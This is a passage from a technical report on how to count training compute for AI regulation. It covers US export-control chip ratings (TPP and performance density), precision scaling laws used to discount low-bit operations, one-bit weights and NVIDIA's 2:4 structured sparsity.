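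Lowering the cutoff to 16 bits would count BF16 training in full, but it would still exclude any work that developers moved to lower-precision formats. If a run of 10^25 operations moved 90% of its work from BF16 to FP8, the count would drop to 10^24, even if the resulting model were just as good. The cutoff would have to be lowered each time developers adopted a lower-precision format. At 4 bits, it would exclude almost nothing that developers use, and the totals would be almost the same as if every operation counted equally.

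## Weighting operations by bit length in export controls

A regulator can avoid choosing a precision cutoff by counting every operation but giving those with fewer bits less weight. The Bureau of Industry and Security has rated AI chips this way since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The rating is a chip's peak speed times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Since 2023 the bureau has called this rating Total Processing Performance (TPP).

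TPP is a rating for hardware. It helps determine whether a chip needs an export licence, and the bureau has also used it to limit how much computing power a buyer or a country can import. It does not measure the total number of operations in a training run.

### The 2022 formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 to the US control list. The entry covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations, was at least 4,800. In the bureau's example, a chip reached 4,800 with 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits.

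Exporters struggled to determine what counted as an operation. The bureau included integer, floating-point and fixed-point arithmetic, and "bit-manipulation operations", which one company thought could mean almost any data processing. For computing units that did not execute ordinary instructions, the rule counted 2N − 1 operations each time a unit produced an output from N inputs. Under a literal reading, a unit that computed A × B + C from three inputs performed five operations, although chip makers count two. Analog units, whose signals have no bit length, had a fixed weight of 8.

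The bit length was ambiguous too. The rule defined it as the highest bit length of "any input or output" of the operation, and the running total usually has more bits than the inputs. An exporter who treated an H100's 8-bit multiply-accumulate as a 32-bit operation, because the total can have 32 bits, would have calculated a score of about 63,000, four times the score at 8 bits. The bureau probably did not intend this, since 16-bit multiplications often accumulate in 32 bits and its example counted them at 16.

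### The definition of TPP

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced this formula with TPP. It had considered publishing a practitioner's guide, as it had for Adjusted Peak Performance in 2006, but chose to simplify the rule instead. The technical notes to entry 3A090 give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, D = A × B + C, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, as it usually does on data sheets. Integer and floating-point formats of the same length get the same weight.

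The bit length is "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation", so the length of the running total no longer matters. An 8-bit multiplication counts as 8 bits even if the chip adds up the products in 32 bits. When the two inputs have different lengths, the longer one counts.

An exporter calculates TPP for each processing unit on the chip and adds up the results. If the chip supports several formats, the exporter uses the one with the highest TPP. The peak rate is the highest rate the manufacturer claims. For chips that can skip zeros, the exporter must use the rate for dense matrices.

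The notes do not define a processing unit, so it is not entirely clear which units to include in the sum. Besides its tensor cores, the H100 has ordinary arithmetic units, whose 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second would add 2,144, or about 14%, to its score. People usually quote H100 scores that include only the tensor cores. The bureau seems to read the definition the same way. In 2026 it named AMD's MI325X as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. By AMD's published speeds, the matrix units alone give that chip a TPP of about 20,900, so adding its ordinary units would put it over the limit.

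### Scores for particular chips

NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a dense 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the original limit of 4,800. The table compares it with later NVIDIA chips. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The B200 speeds are commonly used rounded figures.

| Chip | Input format | Dense peak, trillion operations per second | TPP |
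|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100, H200 | 32-bit, ordinary arithmetic | 67 | 2,144 |
| H100, H200 | 16-bit | 989 | 15,824 |
| H100, H200 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2,250 | 36,000 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| B200 | 4-bit | 9,000 | 36,000 |

The H100's 16-bit and 8-bit scores differ only because of rounding. The B200 has the same score in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats because its speed doubles each time the bit length halves, so adding 4-bit arithmetic did not raise its rating. The B200's TPP is about 2.3 times the H100's. Its rating would have been about 4.5 times as high as the H100's if the bureau had counted every operation equally, regardless of bit length, and used each chip's fastest format.

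The B300, the chip in NVIDIA's GB300 systems, breaks this pattern because its 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate. Tripling the speed while halving the bit length multiplies the score by 1.5, so the 4-bit rate determines the B300's TPP. If its 8-bit peak matched the B200's 4,500 trillion operations per second, its 4-bit peak would be 13,500 trillion and its TPP would be 54,000 instead of 36,000. The extra 4-bit speed would not help a developer who trained entirely in 8 bits.

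The export controls also require TPP to be calculated from dense speeds. Using the H200's sparse 8-bit peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second instead would give it a score of about 31,700, twice its actual TPP.

### Why multiply by bits?

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave clarity as its main reason for changing to TPP. Exporters had found several ways to calculate the old measure, and the bureau wanted "clear, objective criteria". It did not explain why the weight should be proportional to bit length in its replies to comments on entry 3A090 or in its account of the revised entry. It did say it wanted to control chips useful for training advanced AI models with military applications.

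Some weighting makes sense for that purpose. Suppose the bureau had set a limit of 300 trillion operations per second in any format. A chip that performed 400 trillion 8-bit operations and 200 trillion 16-bit operations would exceed it, but a chip that performed 290 trillion in either format would not, even though it would be much faster at 16-bit training. TPP ranks them more sensibly, with 3,200 for the first chip and 4,640 for the second, although the second chip's 8-bit speed adds nothing to its score because it is no higher than its 16-bit speed.

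Proportional weighting also removes "the inflation introduced by short word length operands", which the bureau criticized in Composite Theoretical Performance in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). If a processor's speed doubles each time the word length halves, its TPP is the same at every length. The bureau could therefore include the short formats that AI developers use without giving chips a higher rating just for supporting them.

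The method depends on chip makers continuing to double speeds as they halve bit lengths. It does not show that an 8-bit operation contributes half as much to a trained model as a 16-bit one, and the bureau did not claim that it does. It also does not show that the resources an operation uses are proportional to its bit length.

The weights do not need to be exact for rating chips, because only the format with the highest score counts. An error in another format's weight has no effect unless it changes which format scores highest. In a total for a training run, every operation would contribute, so an error in the weight of 8-bit operations would affect the total in proportion to their share of the work. The use of TPP in export controls is therefore weak support for weighting training compute by bit length.

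### Thresholds and performance density

The 2022 entry did not cover a chip with slow enough connections to other chips, however fast its arithmetic. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections but the same 16-bit speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that some chips the original limits did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those they did. The new entry has no condition on data transfer, although the bureau said in reply to one comment that it had kept the condition.

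The bureau also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It wanted to stop buyers from getting around the limit by using more, smaller chips. Suppose a maker split an 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 9,600 into four 200 mm² chips, each with a TPP of 2,400. Each would be below the limit of 4,800, but the four together would be as fast as the original. Each chip's performance density would still be 12, because its TPP and area would both be a quarter of the original's.

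The entry has two tiers:

| TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Upper |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Lower |

Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are outside the entry at any density. Between 1,600 and 4,800, a chip's classification also depends on its area. With a TPP of 2,000, for example, a chip is in the upper tier if its area is about 338 mm² or less and outside both tiers if its area is more than 625 mm². With a TPP of 4,000, a chip is outside both tiers only if its area is more than 2,500 mm². That is about three times the largest area that standard chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure, so a maker would have to combine several pieces of silicon.

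The area includes only logic dies (pieces of silicon that perform computation) with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in advanced chips, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding a large, cheap die with older transistors. Under a literal reading, however, a chip made entirely with older transistors has a counted area of zero, so its density is undefined.

An exporter needed a licence to send an upper-tier data-centre chip to China, and the bureau would normally refuse. To send a lower-tier data-centre chip, the exporter could use a licence exception after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for a possible objection.

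Chips that makers neither design nor market for data centres are outside the entry if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. Above that limit, exporters of these chips can use the same notification procedure. A gaming chip and a data-centre chip with the same TPP can face very different restrictions because the bureau also considers the maker's intended market.

### Adding up shipments

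Each chip has its own TPP, so regulators can add up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this in its January 2025 diffusion rule, which capped exports to many countries. Most of these countries could each receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027, not counting shipments under separate authorisations. A small-order exception allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

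The country allocation was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, 158,000 A100s or 22,000 B200s. If the B300 had a TPP of 54,000, the allocation would have covered only about 14,600 of them, a third fewer than with B200s, even if both chips were equally fast at 8 and 16 bits. The rule that the highest score counts therefore affects a quota more than a licensing threshold. A chip above a threshold needs a licence however far it exceeds the limit, but under a quota every additional point of TPP reduces the number of chips a country can buy.

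In a February notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau described the licence requirement that accompanied these caps as worldwide for upper-tier chips. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it.

### The 2026 rule for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) used TPP to relax a restriction. Since 15 January 2026, the bureau has reviewed applications to export some chips from the United States to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory.

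The bureau gives the H200 and MI325X as examples. It appears to have set both limits to fit the MI325X, since AMD lists a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second for that chip and its speed gives a TPP of about 20,900. The H200 is well below both limits. The B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is too fast to qualify.

Meeting the limits does not guarantee a licence. The exporter must certify, among other conditions, that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers and that the Chinese recipient will prevent unauthorised remote use. Under the conditions, the aggregate TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the aggregate TPP that the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States, although the bureau's summary refers only to total shipments.

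For a single type of chip, the two versions are equivalent because every unit has the same TPP. They could differ if an application covered several types. Suppose a company had sold 10,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 and 40,000 chips with a TPP of 4,000 in the United States, for a combined TPP of 320 million. If the limit were half of that combined total, the company could export 10,000 of the faster chips and none of the slower ones. With a separate limit for each type, it could export only 5,000 of the faster chips.

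An independent American laboratory must also confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications of every shipment, although it may test a sample. Under the 2023 definition, exporters could rely on the manufacturer's claimed speed. A laboratory cannot confirm a theoretical peak just by running software, because real programs don't reach it. It would presumably have to check the chip's maximum clock speed and number of working multipliers as well.

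### Ratings for whole computers

Entry 3A090 covers individual chips, but other controls apply to whole computers. Some of these controls still use the older 64-bit measure, Adjusted Peak Performance. One commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security which limit to apply to a computer covered by both measures. The bureau replied that TPP measured a single chip, while Adjusted Peak Performance measured the combined performance of several. It acknowledged that a computer could exceed both limits and added a separate category to the older entry for such computers.

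The 2022 rule also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop here means a thousand trillion operations per second. The bureau did not give a formula for weighting the two formats, but multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result for both: 100 × 64 = 200 × 32 = 6,400.

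The supercomputer definition does not extend this weighting to 16 or 8 bits. An H100 has a 64-bit peak of about 67 trillion operations per second, so about 1,500 of them are needed to reach 100 petaflops. If the bureau had added an equivalent limit of 400 petaflops at 16 bits, about 400 H100s would have been enough. An AI cluster can therefore fall outside the definition even if it is much more powerful than a supercomputer at AI work.

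The same rule also had a separate entry with an unweighted limit. It covered chips capable of at least 8 trillion operations per second, at any bit length, for exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The choice of weight mattered little at such a low limit, because even chips far too slow for training large models could reach it.

### Memory and chips made to fit the limits

TPP leaves out memory, which is a serious weakness when the regulator cares about running models as well as training them. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 can move data to and from memory about 40% faster. When a language model generates text, the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, and its multipliers are often idle until the data arrives. The H200 can therefore generate text considerably faster than the H100.

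Any measure based on peak arithmetic speed would miss the difference between these chips, whether or not it weights operations by bit length. A regulator can keep TPP and add a separate limit for memory, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in 2026. Combining arithmetic and memory in one score would require the regulator to choose their relative importance, which varies from one program to another.

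NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its commonly reported 16-bit peak of 148 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its die is about as large as the H100's, at 814 mm², so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would put it in the lower tier. The H20 was therefore outside entry 3A090, but it was well suited to running language models because its memory bandwidth is higher than the H100's. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway, and NVIDIA said the requirement also covered chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

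Chip makers would design products to fit any published limit, so the H20 is not an argument for a different weight. But bit-length weighting in particular can give makers a reason to disable 4-bit capacity. Under the 2026 rule, a chip with an 8-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second would have a TPP of 20,000 at 8 bits. Its 4-bit peak would have to stay below 5,250 trillion operations per second to keep the TPP under 21,000. If the hardware could run three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, the maker would have to disable some of that capacity to sell the chip under the rule, although the chip's 16-bit and 8-bit training speeds would remain the same.

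Whether this is a flaw depends on how useful 4-bit operations are. If developers can train good models in 4 bits, the extra speed makes the chip more capable and should raise its score. If they use 4 bits only for running models, the extra speed still matters to a regulator concerned with military use, but TPP overstates the chip's value for training. The bureau uses the highest-scoring format without distinguishing between training and running models.

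### Formats that fit the definition poorly

The bit length of a block-scaled format depends on what counts as an input. An NVFP4 value averages 4.5 bits once its share of the block's scale is included. Multiplying the B200's 4-bit speed by 4.5 instead of 4 would raise its TPP from 36,000 to 40,500. If an exporter treated the 8-bit scale as an input to the multiplication, the bit length would be 8 and the TPP 72,000.

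The simplest reading of the definition gives a TPP of 36,000. Blackwell's tensor cores apply the scales only after summing a block's products, so the scales are not inputs to the multiplications that TPP counts. This reading leaves out the arithmetic on the scales, but that is a small share of the total because each pair of scales applies to a whole block.

Multiplications with inputs of different lengths are harder to weight fairly. Some methods for running language models store the weights in 4 bits and the values that pass between layers in 8 or 16. If a chip multiplied 4-bit numbers by 16-bit numbers directly, each operation would count as 16 bits, as if both inputs were that long. If the shorter input made the chip faster, its TPP would be higher than that of a chip performing 8-bit operations at the same speed. Using the longer input's length is easy to apply, and it prevents a maker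 from lowering a chip's TPP by shortening only one input.

A number can also take up more bits in memory than the multiplier uses. NVIDIA's TF32 format occupies 32 bits in memory, but the tensor cores use only 19 of them. On the H100, TF32 runs at half the BF16 speed, so counting it as 32 bits gives about the same TPP as BF16, and counting it as 19 gives about 9,400. The choice does not change the H100's rating, because BF16 already gives the higher score. It would matter for a chip whose fastest arithmetic used such a format, and the bureau's definition does not specify which length an exporter should use.

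## Discounting operations by what they contribute to the trained model

Bit-length weighting counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit operation, regardless of how much it contributes to the trained model. A discount based on contribution would count it as 0.9 of a 16-bit operation if 10^24 8-bit operations produced a model as good as one trained with 9 × 10^23 16-bit operations.

This rule fits the regulators' purpose of predicting capability best among its rivals, but the weight is hard to determine. Training a large model twice, once in each format, would cost far too much just to find the weight, so researchers train many small models and extrapolate with a formula.

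### Scaling laws and effective parameters

The formula is a scaling law, which predicts a language model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The usual form is:

L = A / P^α + B / D^β + E

P and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. Researchers fit the five constants to the results of many training runs. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

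Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, add the number format by replacing P with a smaller "effective parameter count". They round three parts of the model: the weights, the activations (the values that pass between layers) and the stored values that attention looks back on. If all three have b bits, the effective count is roughly:

P_eff = P × (1 − e^(−b/γ))^3

The constant γ sets how sensitive the model is to rounding. The bracket is close to 1 at 16 bits and falls increasingly fast as b shrinks. It is cubed because each of the three parts separately reduces the effective parameter count, and the full version gives each part its own γ. A model with 1 billion parameters and an effective count of 0.8 billion should reach the same loss as a 16-bit model with 0.8 billion parameters trained on the same data.

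Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to 465 training runs. The models had 30 million to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, in formats from 3 to 16 bits. They then checked the law's predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They rounded numbers only on the forward pass, and simulated the short formats on H100s instead of using the chips' own low-precision arithmetic.

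Kumar and colleagues chose the formula in which rounding reduces the effective number of parameters because it was simpler and easier to interpret, though another version fit slightly better. On held-out runs with rounded weights, their choice explained 82% of the variation in loss. A version in which rounding reduced the effective amount of data explained 74%, and one in which it reduced both explained 84%.

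### Larger models in fewer bits

The paper's best-known finding is that training a larger model in lower precision can be worthwhile. Kumar and colleagues assume that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its bit length, so their budget is 6 × P × D × b/16. With the same budget and data, a developer can train 1 billion parameters at 16 bits, 2 billion at 8 bits or 4 billion at 4 bits. The fractions in the table are calculated from the constants in the paper's appendix, which include an offset for each part of the model. The short formula omits these offsets.

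| Format | Parameters for the same cost | Fraction effective | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 billion | about 1 | 1.0 billion |
| 8-bit | 2 billion | 0.83 | 1.7 billion |
| 4-bit | 4 billion | 0.19 | 0.8 billion |

The 8-bit model is clearly the best of the three, and the 4-bit model is worse than the 16-bit one. Kumar and colleagues put the best bit length at 7 to 8, whatever the budget, as long as the developer can freely choose the model's size and the amount of data. If the model's size is fixed, the best bit length rises slowly with the budget.

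This result depends on the assumption that an 8-bit operation takes fewer resources than a 16-bit one. If both took the same resources, nobody would accept a loss of 17% of the effective parameters to use 8-bit operations. So the paper uses bit-length weighting to measure the resources a run consumes, and effective parameters to measure what the developer gets from them. If operations contributed to the model in proportion to their bits, the two measures would always agree and switching to a shorter format would gain nothing.

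### Deriving the discount

Suppose a low-precision run trains P parameters on D tokens, which takes C = 6 × P × D operations. Let f be the fraction of parameters that remain effective in the low-precision format, and assume that rounding does not affect the data. The model should then be as good as a 16-bit model with f × P parameters trained on the same D tokens. Training that 16-bit model would take 6 × f × P × D = f × C operations, so the C low-precision operations count as f × C.

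Many 16-bit runs would reach the same loss, and the derivation picks the one that uses the same data, which may not be the one that needs the least compute. The discount is therefore well defined only when rounding is mild. Suppose the model-size and data terms of the scaling law were equal before rounding, with both exponents at 0.5. For f = 0.70, the least compute that an equivalent 16-bit run needs is about 0.69 × C, so the choice of run hardly matters. That minimum falls to about 0.14 × C for f = 0.19 and about 0.004 × C for f = 0.02.

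### Multipliers for each bit length

*QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later method, gives much higher values of f for short formats. It reduces the damage from rounding in three ways. Before rounding, it mixes each value with its neighbours, so that one unusually large value does not make the steps coarse for all the rest. It spaces the steps to minimise the average error. On the backward pass, it ignores the gradients of values that rounding has moved too far.

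Panferov and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 800 million parameters, mostly on 100 tokens per parameter, and fitted a separate multiplier for each bit length. The table applies these multipliers to a run of 10^24 operations and compares them with weights based on bit length, where 16 bits has a weight of 1.

| Bits | Fitted multiplier | Discounted count | Bit-length weight | Bit-length count |
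|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.02 | 1.02 × 10^24 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 7.0 × 10^23 | 0.25 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 4.3 × 10^23 | 0.19 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 0.125 | 1.25 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2 × 10^22 | 0.06 | 6 × 10^22 |

8-bit operations get no discount, because their fitted value is 1.02. The excess over 1 is probably error in the fit, since rounding is unlikely to make a model better. Weighting operations by bit length undervalues 8-bit operations by half and 4-bit operations by almost two-thirds, but it gives 1-bit operations three times their fitted value.

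The multiplier divided by the bit length shows how much a developer gets per unit of resources used. This ratio peaks at 4 bits, where it is 0.175, compared with about 0.13 at 8 bits and 0.06 at 16. Panferov and colleagues therefore put the best format near 4 bits, although they were considering the resources needed to run the finished model, not to train it.

QuEST uses short formats only on the forward pass. The backward pass, which accounts for about two-thirds of the operations, stays in 16 bits. Bit-length weighting therefore gives a "4-bit" QuEST run 1/3 × 0.25 + 2/3 × 1, or 0.75, which is close to the fitted 0.70. The wide gap in the table appears only if the whole run is in 4 bits, and the multipliers do not describe such a run.

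These multipliers also cannot be converted into a sensible weight for each operation. If the 16-bit operations on the backward pass count in full, they alone contribute 0.67 × C. To bring the total to 0.70 × C, each 4-bit operation would have to count as 0.10. In the 3-bit run the total is 0.43 × C, so each 3-bit operation would have to count as less than zero. The discount describes how well a whole run worked, so nobody can add it up operation by operation, as an exporter or a developer can with bit lengths.

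### The same bit length, different discounts

At 4 bits, Kumar and colleagues' constants give f = 0.19, while QuEST's multiplier is 0.70. Part of the difference arises because Kumar and colleagues also rounded the stored attention values, but without that factor their constants still give only 0.23. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the training method, since both teams used integer formats, rounded only the forward pass and trained small models. A run of 10^24 4-bit operations would count as 1.9 × 10^23 using Kumar and colleagues' constants, 2.5 × 10^23 by bit length and 7 × 10^23 using QuEST's multiplier.

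A regulator who fixed a 4-bit discount in 2024 would thus have needed to raise it more than threefold within months. A discount tied to the method would avoid this, but it would reward poor engineering. If two developers performed the same operations on the same data, the one with the worse rounding method would report a lower total.

Floating-point formats add a further complication, because two formats with the same number of bits can divide them differently. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, found that Kumar and colleagues' formula fitted such formats badly at very low precision. They trained 366 models, with 41 million to 679 million parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens, and checked the result on two models with 1.2 billion. Their law leaves P alone and adds a penalty:

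L = A / P^α + B / D^β + E + K × D^β / P^α

K = log2(S) / (c × (x + 0.5)^δ × (m + 0.5)^ν)

S is the block size, meaning the number of values that share a scale factor, x is the number of exponent bits, m is the number of mantissa bits, and c, δ and ν are fitted constants. Larger blocks increase the penalty. More exponent or mantissa bits reduce it, and exponent bits help slightly more. Sun and colleagues estimate that the best trade-off between compute and quality is at 4 to 8 bits over a wide range of compute budgets, with more bits for larger budgets.

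That range may be optimistic for real hardware. Sun and colleagues simulated the formats and rounded only one of the two inputs to each matrix multiplication, choosing the inputs that did the least harm. Chips usually need both inputs in the short format to get the full speedup.

### More data can lower the value of an operation

The penalty in this law grows with the amount of data, so a low-precision model eventually gets worse with further training. Sun and colleagues call the turning point the critical data size, and it increases with model size and with the precision of the format. A rule that counted operations by their contribution would have to subtract those performed beyond this point.

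The law also shows why f cannot be constant. Setting its prediction equal to that of a 16-bit model with f × P parameters gives:

f = (1 + K × D^β / A)^(−1/α)

The value of f depends on the amount of data but not on the number of parameters. Suppose both exponents are 0.5 and a format has f = 0.70 at 10 billion tokens. Then f would be about 0.52 at 40 billion tokens and only about 0.11 at 1 trillion. These exponents are illustrative, but f falls with more data whatever their values.

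Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, reach a different conclusion about large amounts of data. They rounded the inputs to all the multiplications in the linear layers to MXFP4, on both the forward and backward passes. In their scaling law, rounding on the forward pass reduces the effective parameters by one multiplier, and rounding on the backward pass reduces the effective data by another. The discount is the product of the two. If a format left 70% of the parameters and 80% of the data effective, C operations would count as 0.56 × C, and a calculation that ignored the loss of effective data would overstate the total by a quarter.

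In Castro and colleagues' law, more data never makes the model worse. Even if rounding wastes part of the data, the data term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the penalty from having fewer effective parameters. They report that 4-bit training with their method is nearly lossless when data are plentiful, whereas Sun and colleagues' formula predicts that the damage grows as data increase. Their methods may explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues always rounded to the nearest value, which can push the gradients consistently in one direction. Castro and colleagues designed their backward pass to avoid this bias, so that errors tend to cancel over many steps.

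The two laws would therefore give very different discounts for a modern model, because developers now train on far more data per parameter than they used to. Kumar and colleagues cite the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Castro and colleagues went up to 800 tokens per parameter in their experiments.

### Estimates and theory from 2026

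The effective-parameter estimate for weights rounded to 4 bits has held up well in larger models. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, fitted the same kind of formula to models with 0.8 billion to 3.9 billion parameters, rounding only the weights. In their fit, 67% of the parameters remain effective at about 4 bits with evenly spaced values, and 72% with values chosen to suit the weights. The weight factor in Kumar and colleagues' fit gives 70%, from models no more than about an eighteenth of the size.

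The estimates differ much more at one bit. Maskey and colleagues' constants imply that about 30% of the parameters are effective, while Kumar and colleagues' earlier fit implies about 7%. The 7% figure is an extrapolation, since Kumar and colleagues trained no models below 3 bits. Maskey and colleagues also conclude that one-bit weights give the best results for a fixed amount of memory when running the model. They compared a 16-bit model with 4 billion parameters to a one-bit model with 31 billion that takes up similar memory. Training the larger model on the same number of tokens would take almost eight times as many operations, so the result doesn't show how best to use a training budget.

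Theoretical work casts doubt on the assumption that rounding affects parameters but not data. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model simple enough to analyze exactly. When rounding errors have a fixed size, as in integer formats, they reduce both the effective model size and the effective amount of data. Errors that grow with the size of the number, as in floating-point formats, reduce only the effective amount of data. Both kinds of rounding also add an error that depends on the rounding itself.

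If this carries over to language models, the derivation of f × C attributes the damage to the wrong quantity for the formats that developers use most. The arithmetic can still work, since losing a fifth of the effective data reduces 6 × P × D by a fifth, just as losing a fifth of the parameters does. The added error is harder to account for, because if it does not shrink as the run grows, even an unlimited low-precision run is equivalent to only a limited amount of 16-bit compute. FP4 also fits neither category neatly, because its values from 0 to 2 are evenly spaced, like integers, but its larger values are not.

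Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, study the forward and backward passes separately in another simple linear model. They use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is right on average. When they average the parameters over training, rounding only on the forward pass doesn't change the rate at which error falls with compute, but rounding on the backward pass does.

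A constant discount cannot be right if rounding changes the rate at which error falls with compute. If error fell in proportion to C^(−0.100) with exact arithmetic and C^(−0.095) with rounding, then, ignoring constant factors, C rounded operations would be worth C^0.95 exact ones, and f would fall by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. The multipliers from Kumar and colleagues and from QuEST come from runs that rounded only the forward pass, where a constant is easiest to defend. Developers who want the full speed of low-precision hardware have to round the backward pass too.

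### From small runs to large ones

All these fits come from small training runs. The largest run in QuEST, with 800 million parameters and 80 billion tokens, took about 4 × 10^20 operations, and the largest in Maskey and colleagues' fit took about 1.2 × 10^21. Regulators are interested in runs on the scale of 10^25 operations, which is more than 8,000 times the larger of those figures. Kumar and colleagues say their constants are unlikely to be useful elsewhere, because such values depend heavily on the model design and the data. They present the trends as their main result.

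The fits also predict loss, which is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Maskey and colleagues warn that rounding can substantially harm performance on tasks that require longer answers, even when the loss looks acceptable. A discount based on such tasks could differ from one based on loss, and would probably vary from task to task. Comparisons in large production runs avoid the extrapolation, but each tests a particular model and training method.

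Estimates of f for 8-bit training range from 0.83 to about 1. All of them are closer to equal counting than to the 0.5 of bit-length weighting, which loosely supports equal counting. Estimates for 4-bit training range from 0.19 to 0.70, which is too wide to favour any fixed weight, and it would not be sensible to base a legal threshold on them.

### One-bit weights and an energy ratio

Erben and colleagues give an example of a discount that looks similar but is based on energy use. For BitNet, a design for language models with one-bit weights, they divide the usual 6 × P × D by an energy ratio of 38.3, which leaves about 0.16 × P × D. This would reduce the total for the Commission's example with 3.8 billion parameters from 7.5 × 10^22 to about 2 × 10^21. Yet the same study advises regulators to count the operations that the hardware actually performs.

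The example conflicts with that advice, because an energy ratio shows how many conventional operations the same energy could have powered and does not change how many operations a run takes. The converted total therefore depends on the chip as well as the model. If a manufacturer halved the energy of conventional arithmetic and left one-bit arithmetic as it was, the ratio would fall to about 19 and the converted total would double, although the training run had not changed.

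One-bit weights do simplify some of the arithmetic. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a sign, so a strict count could omit those multiplications and keep the additions. That would remove one of the two operations per parameter per token on the forward pass, and one of the two in the backward step that multiplies gradients by weights. The other backward step multiplies gradients by activations, which are not one-bit numbers in this design, so it still takes two operations. The total would be 4 × P × D, about 25 times the converted figure.

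The energy ratio also does not measure what the model learned. Maskey and colleagues estimate that one-bit weights leave about 30% of the parameters effective, so a discount based on learning would give roughly 1.8 × P × D. QuEST's multiplier of 0.02, which applies to models whose activations also have one bit, would give 0.12 × P × D, which is close to the converted figure only by coincidence.

The energy saving also comes mostly after training, when people run the finished model. Developers usually train one-bit models by keeping a precise copy of the weights, rounding it for each forward pass and doing the multiplications in a longer format. Kumar and colleagues point out that rounding only the weights saves no compute during training. Maskey and colleagues note that it usually adds some, because the chip has to do the rounding too. A regulator who followed Erben and colleagues' own advice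 would record about 6 × P × D operations for such a run, nearly all of them at 16 bits or more.

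## Three ways of counting operations on sparse matrices

Multiplying by zero raises the same difficulty as multiplying by a one-bit weight, because a chip can skip the multiplication and still get the right answer. Since 2020 NVIDIA has made chips that skip some of these multiplications, and its advertised speeds often count the skipped operations. US export controls instead use the speed on ordinary matrices. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to count only operations on non-zero values.

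### How a chip skips zeros

Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, describe NVIDIA's method, 2:4 structured sparsity. At least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. The method has three steps:

1. Software takes each group of four weights in a trained model and sets the two smallest to zero, ignoring their signs.
2. It stores the other two weights, each with a 2-bit index that gives its position in the group.
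3. The tensor core uses the indices to select the two matching inputs out of four, and multiplies only those.

Suppose a group of weights is 8, 1, −1 and 6, and the inputs are 2, 3, 5 and 4. The ordinary dot product is 16 + 3 − 5 + 24, or 38. It takes four multiply-accumulates, which count as eight operations. Pruning leaves 8 in position 0 and 6 in position 3, so the tensor core selects the inputs 2 and 4 and calculates 16 + 24, or 40. That takes four operations, but eight are still counted in the sparse peak.

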